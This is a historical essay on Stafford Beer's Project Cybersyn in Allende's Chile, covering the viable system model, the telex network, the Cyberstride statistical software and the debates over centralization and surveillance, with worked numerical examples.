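# Stafford Beer and Project Cybersyn: how Chile's economic control system was conceived and designed, 1971–1973

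## How Beer came to work for Allende's government

Project Cybersyn (in Spanish, Synco) was a system for managing Chile's nationalized industries. The British cybernetician Stafford Beer and a Chilean team designed it between 1971 and 1973 for Salvador Allende's government, and the military coup of 11 September 1973 ended it. It had four parts: Cybernet, a network of telex machines linking state-run firms to Santiago; Cyberstride, programs that searched production figures for signs of trouble; CHECO, a simulator of the Chilean economy; and an operations room where officials would look at the results and decide what to do. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organizations. Beer called it "the science of effective organization".

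Most of the story comes from Beer and the historian Eden Medina. Beer told it in the first person in the second edition of *Brain of the Firm* (1981) and did not pretend to be a neutral adviser. In *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006), Medina reconstructed it from project papers and interviews with participants, and often found that less was in place than Beer had described.

### The factories and the people who ran them

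Allende won the presidency in 1970 with about 37 percent of the vote, 1.3 points ahead of the right-wing candidate. He led Unidad Popular, a coalition of left-wing parties, and planned to introduce socialism within Chile's constitution. His program centered on public ownership of the largest companies. The government worked through CORFO, the state development corporation, which had started in the 1930s as a kind of merchant bank for industry and was now absorbing whole firms every week. Medina reports that by the end of 1971 the state had acquired all the major mining firms and 68 other important companies.

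The government did not fully control the pace of expropriation. Workers sometimes seized their factories against Allende's explicit wishes, and fewer than a quarter of the firms that the state expropriated in the first year had been on its list. A 1932 decree allowed the government to replace a firm's management with an *interventor*, a manager it chose. Many interventors were capable and hard-working, but some were unqualified and a few were corrupt. The coalition made things worse by dividing the posts equally among its parties, even when a party had few capable candidates. In some plants the workers would not listen to a manager from a rival party, and the factory came to be run through party meetings. New managers also could not always find out what their predecessors had been doing. According to Beer, most foreign managers left the country at once, many with the company's records and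 some with the order books.

For a year, economic growth hid much of this. Real wages in the factories rose by 30 percent on average, production by 13.7 percent and consumption by 11.6 percent. But once the plants reached full capacity, hiring more people only lowered productivity, while demand kept rising. Officials needed to see quickly where production was failing but could not. Chile's existing economic statistics were six months behind, according to Medina (2014) in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*, the Spanish version of her article.

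### Beer's road to Chile

War service cut short Beer's philosophy degree, and afterwards he rose quickly into management in the steel industry. In 1950 a friend gave him *Cybernetics*, the book with which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded the field two years earlier. Beer wrote to Wiener about using these ideas in steelmaking, and Wiener, who knew little about business, invited him to MIT. From 1956 to 1961 Beer headed the cybernetics and operations research group at United Steel, Britain's largest steel company, where he had a scientific staff of more than seventy. Operations research, which the Allied forces had relied on during the war, uses mathematical models to guide practical decisions. Beer then left to run a consultancy called SIGMA, short for Science in General Management.

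In 1962 the director of Chile's steel industry asked SIGMA, Beer's consulting firm, for help. Beer had never been to South America and thought he could not spare the time, so he sent a team of English and Spanish staff. Their work spread from steel to the railways, and they hired students to help keep up with it. One was Fernando Flores, who was studying industrial engineering at the Catholic University in Santiago. Flores read Beer's books, taught operations research, and in 1969 helped to found MAPU, a small party of young intellectuals that joined Allende's coalition. Allende's government rewarded him by making him general technical manager of CORFO, and he brought Beer's ideas with him. He was 28, and his post was the third-highest in the corporation and the one closest to the daily running of the nationalized factories.

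By then Beer had turned from companies to governments. In an essay titled "The Liberty Machine" he imagined a state run from a series of operations rooms, where computers would condense up-to-date information from the systems the rooms monitored. Officials would act on the basis of information rather than rank, so one who learned of a problem could deal with it at once. In such a government, Beer wrote, "competent information is free to act". In *Project Cybersyn*, Medina finds ideas from the essay in Beer's later plan for Chile. In her book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), she notes that Beer did not explain what makes information competent or who decides when experts disagree. She adds that it is unclear how he would have distinguished useless bureaucracy from the checks and balances that slow officials down to prevent abuse.

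### Ten days in Santiago

On 13 July 1971 Flores wrote to Beer for advice, saying he was now in a position to apply scientific ideas about management "on a national scale – at which cybernetic thinking becomes a necessity". Beer replied, "I would surrender any of my retainer contracts" for the chance to take part. A month later they met at the Athenaeum, Beer's club in London. Flores had little English and Beer had no Spanish, so they spoke a mixture of French, English and Latin. Flores had already gathered a small group inside CORFO and asked Beer to direct it. Beer remembered being asked to take charge "in some as yet undefined sense", and at that stage he agreed only to a visit.

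Beer arrived in Chile on 4 November 1971, as Allende's government was celebrating its first anniversary. CORFO paid him $500 a day. The team had about ten people from various disciplines, most of them friends of Flores, and by Beer's account they worked to exhaustion for eight days. The next spring, Allende wrote to ask Beer for more of his time and "a more executive role", and in May 1972 Beer became scientific director, with Flores as political director.

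The team's textbook was the manuscript of *Brain of the Firm*, which Beer had just sent to his publisher. Beer recalled that its vocabulary became their common language and made long explanations unnecessary. Raúl Espejo, the project's senior manager in Chile, remembers more difficulty. In *Cybersyn*, he describes long sessions in which Beer explained his model, followed by questions that the book did not answer. The team had to decide whether a company's finance department was one of its operating units, and whether quality control belonged with production, with the managers above it, or with planning. They also had to decide which levels of Chilean industry needed autonomy. They either asked Beer or worked out the answers themselves.

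On 12 November Beer went to La Moneda, the presidential palace, to explain the plan to Allende. Accounts differ on who went with him. Beer wrote that he went with the undersecretary for economics. Medina, who also interviewed the interpreter, a former naval officer named Roberto Cañete, writes that only Cañete went with Beer, while the team waited in a hotel bar across the street. Beer took half an hour to sketch his model on a sheet of paper, one level at a time. Because Allende had trained as a pathologist, Beer explained the model by comparing it to the nervous system.

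Allende wanted to know that the system would be "decentralizing, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". He found it hard to accept that Chile could regulate its economy in real time when no rich country had done so. He also asked how a small socialist state could survive in a capitalist world, a question that Beer admitted ten years later he still could not answer. When Beer drew the top box, which he had reserved for the president, Allende threw himself back in his chair and said "at last, *el pueblo*" (the people). Beer took this as a sign of humility in a man who enjoyed his sash and his throne-like chair. Medina reads the remark more politically, since Allende often equated his own leadership with the rule of the people. The story depends heavily on Beer's account, which Medina notes is always the source for this anecdote, one of the most popular about the project. Her own retelling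 adds only the interview with Cañete. Allende certainly told them to go ahead quickly.

### The viable system model

The diagram Beer drew for Allende addressed a problem of *variety*, the number of states a system can be in. A workshop with ten machines, each either running or stopped, has 2¹⁰ or 1,024 possible states, and one with twenty machines has more than a million. The psychiatrist and cybernetician Ross Ashby had shown how variety limits a regulator, meaning anyone trying to keep a system steady. Suppose D different disturbances can strike the system, the regulator has R different responses, and no single response turns two disturbances into the same result. The regulator then cannot bring the number of different results below D/R. With 1,024 disturbances and 32 responses, at least 32 results remain possible. To guarantee just one, the regulator needs 1,024 responses. This is the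 *law of requisite variety*, usually shortened to "only variety can absorb variety."

Beer thought detailed command from Santiago would fail, whatever its political merits, because a country's factories can go wrong in more ways than a ministry has responses. He looked instead to *homeostasis*, the tendency of a system to keep its critical variables within the limits it needs to survive, as a body keeps its temperature. To achieve control in this sense, which means self-regulation, a manager should connect the parts of an organization so that each can adjust to changes in the others, and should leave most problems to the people closest to them. According to *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, Beer told a UNESCO audience in 1969 that managers should change a system's structure and let its behavior follow.

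Beer recommended a structure called the *viable system model*, which describes any organization able to survive in a changing environment. He based its five levels on the human nervous system. System One consists of the units that do the work, each largely free to run itself. System Two, which Beer compared to the spinal cord, carries information among those units and up to their managers. System Three manages the whole organization from day to day. System Four monitors the outside environment and plans ahead, and System Five sets the overall direction. The upper two levels normally intervene only if the lower three fail to solve a serious problem in the time allowed.

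Beer added the principle of *recursion*, which holds that every viable system contains viable systems and sits inside another, all with the same five-level structure. In the first paper he wrote in Santiago, he traced this chain from the world of nations down through the Chilean state, industry, the sector, the enterprise and the plant to the individual worker. He had a practical reason for insisting on recursion, since one computer program can serve every system in the chain if they all have the same structure and report in the same units. Medina describes the design for two links of the chain, a single enterprise and CORFO itself.

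| Level | Task | In one enterprise | In CORFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| System One | Production | The plants | Sector committees, such as textiles, forestry and steel |
| System Two | Information and coordination | Information unit | Telex network (Cybernet) and software (Cyberstride) |
| System Three | Day-to-day management | Director of operations | General management |
| System Four | Development and planning | Development office | Operations room and simulator (CHECO) |
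| System Five | Overall direction | Interventor and board | Executive vice-president and top direction |

The four parts of Cybersyn all fall in Systems Two and Four. Beer thought most organizations lacked System Four, the planning level, and hardly any Chilean state enterprise had it. The table shows a design that CORFO did not follow in practice. Medina found that the recorded management practices of the nationalized enterprises did not match the model, and that the plan to set up similar hierarchies in the plants, enterprises and sector committees was never realized.

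The model also gave Beer a position on how much the center should decide, a question that divided Chilean socialists. He thought the usual choice between centralized and decentralized firms was a "canard" that made no physiological sense, since a body needs both its reflexes and its brain. He believed the right degree of centralization should be computed. In Chile, this meant setting how long an enterprise had to correct a fault before the sector committee above it received a warning. A longer period gave the enterprise more freedom and the center less control. According to Medina, Beer believed that the correct period would leave each firm as much autonomy as the stability of the whole allowed, and he called setting these periods "designing freedom".

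That improves on arguing about centralization in the abstract, because it replaces a slogan with a number that people can inspect and change. But someone must decide what counts as stability, and for whom, before the number can be calculated. In Chile, engineers from CORFO and the state technology institute set the periods. Allende did not always sound as committed to decentralization as he had when he met Beer at La Moneda. He told the French writer Régis Debray that he favored a centralized economy in which "companies will have to conform to the Government's planning".

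### The first plan

Beer finished the plan in mid-November 1971, under pressure from Oscar Garretón, the undersecretary for economics, who had told him how little time there was. Copper brought in at least four-fifths of Chile's foreign earnings and its price had fallen, foreign credit had dried up, and the reserves would run out within a year. Beer had long argued that the time a manager has for a decision is part of the problem, so a year-long study is useless to a manager who must decide by the end of the month. He therefore set a deadline of 1 March 1972, three and a half months away (he counted it as four and a half). By then the team was to have a preliminary system working for a sample of enterprises in a sample of sectors. It was meant to "demonstrate the main features of cybernetic management" and begin to help with real decisions.

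The sources differ on one word in the statement of purpose. Medina quotes the proposal as describing a system of "information and control", but the version Beer printed in 1981 says "information and regulation". If Beer made the change himself, he may have wanted to avoid "control", a word his critics had used against him.

Chile had no foreign exchange for new computers, so the plan relied on existing ones. ECOM, the state computing company, had four mainframes and could offer time on one. Teams in Santiago would connect the factories by telex and equip a first operations room. They would also study the major plants to decide which figures each should report, and work out a standard way of drawing the plants as flow charts. The members would come from many disciplines, on the condition that none of them was "to despise the professional area of any other". Beer would go home to find someone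 to write the software and to look into a simulator.

Beer assigned the job of writing the software to the London office of the consulting firm Arthur Andersen in January 1972. He explained that ECOM's programmers had too much other work to meet the deadline. Medina says Beer and Flores divided the work between Britain and Chile to save money as well as time, with the British writing a temporary version to prove the idea and Chilean engineers building the permanent one. Beer's report from that January suggests instead that the London firm was to write both.

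When Beer returned in March, the team had grown to 35. He later wrote that it had accomplished the plan as intended, apart from the operations room, which was still only an information headquarters. In Medina's more modest account, ECOM produced the first results from the temporary software in mid-March, as a simulation of the planned daily routine, but the permanent version still depended on a study of every nationalized enterprise, and work on the simulator had barely begun. The team had met its deadline with a demonstration, roughly as the plan had promised, but the system was not yet much help to people running factories.

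The whole project had been called Project Cyberstride until the March visit, when the team renamed it Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy", and kept "Cyberstride" for the software alone. The new name was awkward in Spanish, so in Chile it became Synco, for *Sistema de Información y Control*. Beer also restated the project's aim, which was now to bring the network, the software and the simulator together in the operations room. He wanted the room installed by November 1972.

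## Cybernet, the telex network

Beer wanted current figures because he thought late ones did harm. In "Fanfare for Effective Freedom", a lecture he gave in February 1973, he argued that economies move in cycles, so a government working from old statistics responds to a phase that has already passed. If half a cycle passes between an event and the policy response taking effect, the correction arrives when the economy has swung the other way, and makes the swing worse.

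Suppose, as an invented example, that output rises 10 points above normal and falls 10 points below it every 24 months. Officials need six months to collect their figures, about the delay in Chile's own statistics, and their policies take another six months to work. They always try to cancel half the swing they see. Figures from the peak reach the ministry six months later, and its measures to slow the economy take effect six months after that, when output is already 10 points below normal. The measures lower it by another 5 points. A year later, the stimulus that the ministry ordered for the slump takes effect at the peak of the next boom, and the swing has grown from 10 points to 15.

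In general, if the swing is A, the cycle lasts T months, the total delay is L months and policy tries to cancel a fraction k of the original swing, the new swing is A√(1 + k² − 2k cos(2πL/T)). With A = 10, T = 24 and k = ½, this gives:

| Months to collect figures | Months for policy to act | Resulting swing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | No policy | 10.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 15.0 |
| 0 | 6 | 11.2 |
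| 0 | 2 | 6.2 |

Instant figures alone would not stabilize the economy in this example. Policy helps only if the total delay falls below about five months, so the government must act faster as well as get its figures sooner. Medina reports that Flores and Beer both believed information without action is a waste. The example also assumes a regular cycle, and much of Chile's trouble in 1972 did not follow one. A government running out of foreign currency, or a factory running out of fuel, needs prompt information for simpler reasons than timing policy to a cycle.

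### Machines and lines

A telex machine worked like a typewriter attached to a line. Each had its own number, like a telephone, and a message typed on one was printed on another, whose operator could type a reply. Messages could travel over existing telephone lines, microwave links or satellites. Luckily for the team, ENTEL, the state telecommunications company, had 400 telex machines in storage. According to Medina, the previous government had bought them in the 1960s and never installed them. In an earlier article, she writes instead that the team took over a teletype network previously used to track satellites. The project may well have used both.

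Computers were harder to find, since Chile had fewer than fifty in 1968. The project had one shared mainframe, at first an IBM 360/50, the best machine ECOM had. Demand from other users pushed processing delays past 48 hours, which wasted much of the time that telex had saved. The project then moved to a Burroughs 3500, which was in less demand.

Chilean engineers had linked distant offices to a computer before Beer arrived. Álvarez and Gutiérrez describe in *El proyecto Cybersyn* the network that the state bank, Banco del Estado, opened in September 1969 to handle its business across the country, using an IBM 360/40. The state railways had already built a smaller network. These projects gave Chileans experience in sending data over long distances, which makes the speed of the work in 1972 less surprising. Cybernet needed less advanced equipment than the bank's network, but its members were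 harder to bring together because they were firms from many industries, each with its own manager.

The team planned to put a telex machine in every nationalized firm along Chile's three-thousand-mile length. To win over reluctant managers, it sometimes offered to install the machine free. Cañete, Beer's interpreter, recalled that owners of private factories also asked to join because they wanted the free telex. Their interest is good evidence that the machines were useful, though it provides little evidence of demand for cybernetic management.

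### A day's figures

Once a day, each factory sent a few figures by telex, such as the raw materials and energy it had used and the share of workers who were absent. Espejo (2022) writes in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* that the figures went first to CORFO and from there to ECOM. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers at ECOM, remembered his office receiving data from individual enterprises each afternoon. His staff ran the data through the Cyberstride software on the mainframe, which checked for values outside the expected range, and sent the results by telex to the control room at CORFO.

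The two accounts of who heard about a problem next differ, but in neither did the factory get the head start that Beer had intended. He had wanted the interventor to hear first. Benadof recalled that his office sent results to CORFO without notifying the interventors at all. Telexes in the project's archive, which *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* draws on, show ECOM staff alerting the enterprise, the CORFO telex room and Espejo at the same time. The telexes date from the period, so they deserve more weight than a memory decades later, although the routine may have varied.

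The figures came once a day at best, although Beer's early reports described the system as real-time control. Often someone in Santiago first had to remind a manager to send them, which Benadof remembered as very frustrating. He and Espejo could not compel factories to take part, and many managers doubted that the system was worth the trouble. Beer told critics that the system was not automated because it relied on "human interfaces" at many points. Espejo admits that in practice data and reports arrived a few days late, which he says the team called "almost real time".

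Beer argued that daily figures were close enough to real time for the purpose. By his own argument about cycles, he was right, since a three-day delay is less than half a percent of a 24-month cycle, whereas a six-month delay is a quarter of it. But a factory with two days' fuel left could not wait three days. In that kind of emergency, a manager's ability to type a message and get an answer mattered more than the statistical routine.

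Álvarez and Gutiérrez cite another limitation from Espejo's own reflections. Enterprises communicated poorly with one another, partly for technical reasons but mainly because of habit and the way the team had designed the system. Beer's theory relied on direct links between enterprises, but most daily traffic went to Santiago and back.

### How many firms took part

The team planned to have thirty enterprises online by August 1972. By May 1973 the system included 26.7 percent of the nationalized industries, or more than a hundred, a figure Medina attributes to Allende. These enterprises brought in about half the sector's revenue, so the average firm inside the system earned roughly 2.7 times as much as the average firm outside it. Starting with the large firms made sense because each telex machine and factory study then covered more of the economy.

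However, the firms were connected only "to some degree", and the percentage does not measure how many sent usable figures every day. Participation could also end when a firm's manager changed. Beca, a former director of ECOM, was the interventor at Mademsa, which made electrical equipment. He recalled that the firm stopped all its work on Cybersyn when he left.

### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 a truck owners' association with 40,000 members went on strike to stop the government from creating a state trucking body alongside it. Shopkeepers, professional associations, bank employees and some student and peasant organizations joined in. The strikers wanted to halt the economy and, in Medina's account, to prepare the way for a coup. Chile is so long and narrow that without trucks the government could not move food, fuel or raw materials to where they were needed.

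Flores proposed a command centre in the presidential palace. Mario Grandi, an engineer on the Cybersyn team, estimated that it brought together about 35 people, including Allende, his ministers, the leaders of the coalition parties and representatives of the national labor federation. Each could call on contacts in their own organization to get things done. Flores also set up centres for transport, industry, energy, banking, agriculture, health and the supply of goods. Telex linked them to the palace, often through machines that the Cybersyn team had already installed. Medina points out in *How to Manage a National Economy* that the team's main design decision here was where to put each machine. A secret telephone network of 84 numbers connected the most important people.

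The telex room at CORFO, which had twenty machines, became the centre for industry. Beer called the noise "indescribable" and put the traffic at about 2,000 messages a day, a figure that also appears in Medina's interview with Flores. The network now carried messages from Arica in the far north to Punta Arenas in the far south, well beyond the factories it was meant for.

An enterprise that was short of fuel, for example, would report it by telex, and the industrial centre would pass the message to others that could help. Officials also used the network to find free trucks and learn which roads the strikers had blocked. Espejo gave the example of an interventor who knew that the materials he needed were in Valparaíso but had to find a truck to fetch them. He could ask his sector committee, which could tell another firm to send one. "With bureaucratic procedures it would have been more difficult",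 Espejo said. The committees thus supplied some of the cooperation between firms that the daily routine lacked, though the requests still went through CORFO.

Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, said the network allowed the government to coordinate about 200 trucks with loyal drivers against a strike by 40,000 truckers. He also valued telexes because, unlike telephone calls, they left a written record that officials could check to see why something had gone wrong and correct it.

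The government survived, and several participants gave the network much of the credit. The figure of 40,000 was the association's whole membership, not all of whom necessarily stopped driving. If the ratio of available to missing trucks was anything like one to 200, good coordination could have replaced only a small part of the missing transport. It could still have made a large difference by sending those few trucks to the factories and towns where delays would do the most harm.

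Workers kept much of the economy going themselves. They defended factories against paramilitary attacks, adapted machines to new tasks and set up neighborhood networks to distribute essential goods. Groups from different plants together seized private firms that had stopped production. Drawing on the historian Peter Winn, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* gives this self-organization a central role and describes the telex network as a link between the workers' efforts and the government's. The secret telephones and the people in the command centres also mattered, and Flores later played down the machines, saying "Forget technology." Allende also brought three senior officers into his cabinet, a political step that did not depend on telex.

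These causes are hard to separate because the testimony about the network comes mainly from people who built it or worked with it. Flores, Beer and Espejo had reason to remember it as decisive. Silva is a better witness, since he used the network to do another job, but he too was a CORFO official. No one has shown how many of the 2,000 daily messages changed a decision, or how many shortages officials would have solved by telephone. The evidence does support the narrower claim that telex let a small group in Santiago learn of shortages within hours and send scarce trucks where they could do the most good. The mainframe and Beer's five-level model contributed little to that success.

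After the strike, the government continued to use the network. Each day, staff at CORFO combined information from across the country into a single report, which a messenger took to La Moneda. Its charts, some hand-drawn, covered production, transport and trouble spots. The figures were a few days old, much more current than earlier statistics. The reports continued until September 1973. Medina found them among documents from the period, so they do not depend on anyone's memory of the strike. They are the best evidence that Cybernet changed the government's ordinary work. Medina calls the network the only part of Cybersyn that the government used regularly.

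### What Flores and Beer learned from it

The strike raised the standing of everyone on the team. A few weeks later another member, Herman Schwember, wrote that the team's real power and influence had outgrown its wildest fantasies. Allende made Flores minister of economics, and Flores believed his work during the strike was the reason.

In his new post, Flores lost much of his faith in the project. He still found Cybersyn useful, but it could do nothing about runaway inflation, the lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices or hoarding for the black market, and he now had to reckon with a possible coup. Years later, in an interview for *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, he said his problem in the cabinet had been "the configuration of reality, persuading other people", not variety, which Beer's system was built to handle. As his duties grew, he drew away from the project, and in 1973 Beer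 complained that their relationship, excellent when Flores was an undersecretary, had almost completely broken down.

Beer drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He knew something of what the workers had done during the strike, and it looked to him like a complex system organizing itself, as his theory predicted. In December 1972 he wrote a report, "One Year of (Relative) Solitude", in which he extended his plans from production to distribution and consumption and proposed that workers control the technology. The new scheme started with the Chilean people and ended with the ministry of economics, and Cybersyn supplied only one of its inputs.

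The strike gave both men grounds for their conclusions. It had shown that quick communication could help people organize themselves, and that the government's opponents could threaten its survival in ways production figures would not capture. Flores's conclusion fits the following months better, because the problems he listed were not ones a factory could report by telex. Some of Beer's Chilean colleagues told him that his larger plans were politically unrealistic. In reply to one of Beer's last reports, Espejo said that ideological questions were secondary for the government in the short term, and that the team could do more against bureaucracy by building models that solved economic problems.

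## Cyberstride, the statistical software

Officials at CORFO could not have read daily figures from more than a hundred factories, so Cyberstride selected the few that mattered. It compared each figure with the same plant's past figures, discarded ordinary variation and reported the rest. Beer had developed a similar system for steelworks between 1949 and 1953, using desk calculators and control charts, which are graphs that help factory inspectors distinguish real faults from normal variation. In Chile he applied the idea to managing a whole industrial economy.

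### Measuring a factory

Teams of operations researchers visited each plant and drew it as a *quantified flow chart*. Each process was a box sized to match the quantity it handled, and thicker lines between boxes meant larger flows. A reader could see at a glance whether most of a plant's material passed through one machine. The industrial designer Gui Bonsiepe and his team set common rules for the charts, including their colors and the curve of their lines, so that anyone who could read one plant's chart could read another's.

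By July 1972 the teams were working in four groups of sectors, the light, consumer, construction and heavy branches of industry. The heavy branch was delicate because its steel, energy and petrochemical firms had long belonged to the state and had their own senior managers and operations researchers. Beer asked each management separately for its cooperation and, by his account, mostly got it.

The team used the chart to choose which figures the plant would report, such as its stocks of raw materials and finished goods and the output of any process that might become a bottleneck. Medina puts the number at about five variables per plant, while Beer wrote that ten or a dozen indices were enough, though they may have been counting different things.

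One of the figures was absenteeism. Beer had always wanted a measure of social unease, and this was the best approximation he could think of, based on research from the 1950s that linked absence to morale. It is rough because people also miss work when they are ill or cannot get there. Beer also wanted each factory to be free to add its own indices without telling anyone what they measured. The computer would still monitor them for the factory's managers.

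### Three ratios

Tons of cement and numbers of refrigerators cannot go through the same statistical test as they stand, so the team turned every figure into a ratio between 0 and 1. Each ratio used two of three quantities. *Actuality* is what the plant does today, *capability* is what it could do today with its present means, and *potentiality* is what it could do if someone removed its bottlenecks. The team agreed on the last two with the plant's management and stored them in the computer, and the actual figure came in by telex. The ratios are:

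- latency = capability / potentiality
- productivity = actuality / capability
- performance = actuality / potentiality

In Beer's example, a plant that could produce 1,000,000 tons without its bottlenecks can currently produce 800,000, so its latency is 0.8. To extend the example with an invented figure, suppose one day's output runs at a rate equivalent to 600,000 tons. Productivity is then 600,000/800,000, or 0.75, and performance is 600,000/1,000,000, or 0.6. Performance always equals latency times productivity, here 0.8 × 0.75, because capability (the 800,000 tons) cancels out.

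Low productivity and low latency have different remedies. A manager can often raise productivity within days, for example by finding missing materials, but raising latency usually takes investment. For costs and labor, where less is better, the team inverted the ratios so that a higher number was always better. Suppose a job uses 100 workers, could be done by 80 with present methods, and would need only 60 without its bottlenecks. Dividing actuality by capability would give a productivity of 1.25, wrongly suggesting that the job used labor well. With the ratios inverted, productivity is 80/100, or 0.8, latency is 60/80, or 0.75, and performance is 60/100, or 0.6.

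The ratios were only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate them. If the managers of the first plant had put its capability at 700,000 tons instead of 800,000, its productivity would have risen from 0.75 to 0.86 without any extra output. Performance would have stayed at 0.6, because latency would have fallen to match. Performance is therefore the safer figure for comparing plants, although a manager could still inflate it by understating potentiality.

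### Telling a real change from noise

When a figure arrived, the program compared it with a sample of about sixty earlier values to catch implausible numbers. It then calculated the three ratios and transformed them mathematically, because ratios that cannot exceed 1 tend to have a lopsided distribution. After that, it checked for signs of change.

The method for this last step was new. Beer and his consultants in London had just settled on a different one when Alan Dunsmuir, who managed the work there, telephoned Beer late one night about "A Bayesian Approach to Short-Term Forecasting", an article by Harrison and Stevens in the December 1971 issue of *Operational Research Quarterly*. Beer stayed up all night reading it, and the next day they replaced their method with the one it described. Beer called this a bold step, since they knew nothing about how the new method would perform.

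Harrison and Stevens allowed for four explanations of each new value. There may have been no change beyond the usual variation. The value may be a transient, such as the effect of a power cut that lasts one day. The index may have changed slope and begun to rise or fall steadily, or it may have taken a step to a new level where it will stay. Each explanation starts with a probability. The program multiplies that probability by the chance of seeing the new value if the explanation is true, then divides by the total so that the four results add up to 1. In symbols, for explanation *i* and new value *x*:

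P(i | x) = P(i) × P(x | i) / Σⱼ P(j) × P(x | j)

Suppose a plant's productivity has stayed close to 0.80 for weeks, and today's figure is 0.70. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a value near 0.70 | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.26 |
| Transient | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.018 | 0.51 |
| Change of slope | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.06 |
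| Step | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.006 | 0.17 |

A transient is now the most likely explanation, but only because transients were already more common than steps, and a single low value fits both equally well. Suppose the next day's figure is 0.71. If the first drop was a transient, or if nothing had changed, the index should be about 0.80, so let the probability of 0.71 be 0.02 in both cases. Let it be 0.05 for a change of slope, which should have lowered the index further, and 0.40 for a step. Ignoring the possibility of a new change on the second day, the same calculation raises the probability of a step to 0.79 and lowers that of a transient to 0.12.

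Beer especially liked that the method became more sensitive when it detected a possible change. While the level of an index was in doubt, the method gave more weight to the next few values. It could only project a change that had already begun to affect the figures, so it could give a manager useful warning of a machine that was slowly wearing out, but not of a truckers' strike. Beer therefore overstated its abilities when he said that there was nothing retrospective about the system and that it was "wholly oriented to prediction".

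### Writing and calibrating the programs

Arthur Andersen began work on 10 January 1972. Its consultants estimated that they could not finish a reliable version before 19 June, but Beer wanted something usable by 13 March. He suggested delivering a rough version in March and correcting it until June. The consultants persuaded him that a program written that fast would contain too many shortcuts to be worth correcting, so one team wrote a temporary version while another wrote the permanent one.

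The temporary version produced its first printout on 21 March. Beer excitedly telexed a colleague in England that Cyberstride really worked and that they had done the impossible. In Santiago, Benadof's team at ECOM revised the London programs and ran them. Beer publicly praised the Chilean scientists but, as Medina points out, did not mention his British colleagues. Álvarez and Gutiérrez treat ECOM's part in Cybersyn as evidence of Chile's own technical skill. Both groups deserve credit, since the first working programs came from London but were no use until people in Chile had fitted them to real factories.

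The team had to tune the method separately for every index, which was slow. In May 1972, eight indices took a week, mainly because computer time was short. At that rate, a hundred firms with ten indices each would have taken more than two years. The programmers later automated some of the tuning, and by July the temporary version was routinely handling thirty indices, enough for about three plants by Beer's count of indices per plant. The permanent version, due at the end of August, produced its first printout on 11 November.

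Beer nevertheless wrote that some 400 enterprises, or 70 percent of the "socio-industrial economy", were operating the system by about this time. His figure is hard to reconcile with the one Allende gave the following May, which was little more than a hundred. Allende's figure fits the pace of calibration much better, although many more firms may have been sending telexes than had indices ready for the software.

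In 1973 the American computer expert Herb Grosch doubted that anyone could have built such a system in so short a time. Beer's Chilean team had raised a similar doubt in 1971, when they asked how they could get twenty years ahead of the world with outdated equipment. Beer answered that rich countries had better computers but had never understood how to use them in management. The printouts show that Grosch would have been wrong to dismiss the software altogether. But the program worked on only thirty indices, so he had reason to doubt the larger claim that it could monitor a country's industry.

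### How a warning was to travel

Beer used a limestone crusher in Arica, in the far north, to explain who should receive which information. Sending its daily output figures to the minister of economics would be absurd, he argued, because the minister had no use for them. If the crusher's index changed in a worrying way, the computer should warn the plant's own managers, who would then have an agreed time to fix the problem in whatever way they chose.

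Suppose a plant's managers have three days to bring the index back within its normal limits. If they do, nobody above them hears of the problem. Otherwise, the warning becomes an *algedonic signal*, from the Greek for pain and pleasure, and goes to the enterprise that runs the plant. If the enterprise doesn't solve the problem in its own allotted time, the signal goes to the sector committee, then to the branch, and in principle to the minister. Beer said it would be a disgrace if a signal ever reached the minister, because every level below would have failed.

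The signal had to be automatic because managers might be too proud, too lazy or too corrupt to report their own troubles. Beer saw that the system "could become oppressive" by reporting on people automatically. As a safeguard, he told the teams to agree on the recovery time for each index with the people in the plant. He thought people would accept automatic reports of their difficulties if they controlled the terms. In Medina's account, however, the engineers determined the times, so the teams may not always have followed Beer's instructions.

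### Figures for the sector and the ministry

Higher levels also needed regular information of their own, but Beer observed that all production takes place in plants, so a sector's figures must be built from plant figures. The team called a plant's indices *atomic* and the combined ones *molecular*. Each level would run its own combined indices through Cyberstride and receive only its own warnings.

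The hard part was combining the plants' indices into one for the whole sector. A sector might have two cement plants, one able to make 800 tons a day and the other 200, with productivities of 0.9 and 0.5. Weighted by capability, the sector's productivity is (720 + 100)/1,000, or 0.82. If the small plant then stops, the figure falls only to 0.72. That may be a fair measure of the tonnage, but if the small plant is the only one making a special cement for dams, all dam construction in the country stops too. A good index would have to reflect a plant's role in the economy as well as its size.

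Beer admitted that his team solved these problems "in a rather rough-and-ready fashion". One member, Juan Bulnes, worked out a theoretical scheme in which indices combined like the branches of a tree. But the connections between factories do not always form a tree, since one plant may supply several industries and buy from some of its own customers. Beer was still looking for a suitable mathematical structure when he wrote his account.

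### Did the design protect autonomy?

The project became public before the government was ready. On 7 January 1973 the British *Observer* ran a story headlined "Chile run by computer", and Beer believed the headline set the tone for later coverage. He urged the government to respond at once with a full presentation to the press. Others feared sabotage by the opposition, and after a week of making and reversing decisions, the government did nothing.

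In the months that followed, the Chilean magazines *Ercilla* and *Qué Pasa* and the British *New Scientist* and *Science for People* accused the project of surveillance or of concentrating too much power in the government. In *Science for People*, John Adams called Beer's model "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny". Beer had said in his "Fanfare" lecture that liberty could be computed for any system whose objectives were known. Adams replied that Chileans were fighting over those objectives, so the system would strengthen whichever side controlled it.

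Beer dismissed as "hysteria" the attacks in two British journals, which he did not name. His more serious answer was the system's design, which gave each level only the information it needed and let plants deal with their own problems first. He had a good case on surveillance of individuals, because the software handled stocks, output and a single ratio for absence, without names. He had also wanted to discard the figures once the computer had used them, to avoid creating a vast bureaucracy, but the team kept them for the time being to compare with the government's economic plan.

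The charge of centralization is harder to dismiss. CORFO learned of problems at once, whether ECOM told it alone, as Benadof recalled, or also told the factory, as the telexes show. This broke the central promise of the design. Nothing suggests that CORFO used this knowledge to bully managers, and many of them ignored its requests for data anyway, but they were free to do so because the government was weak rather than because Beer's software protected them.

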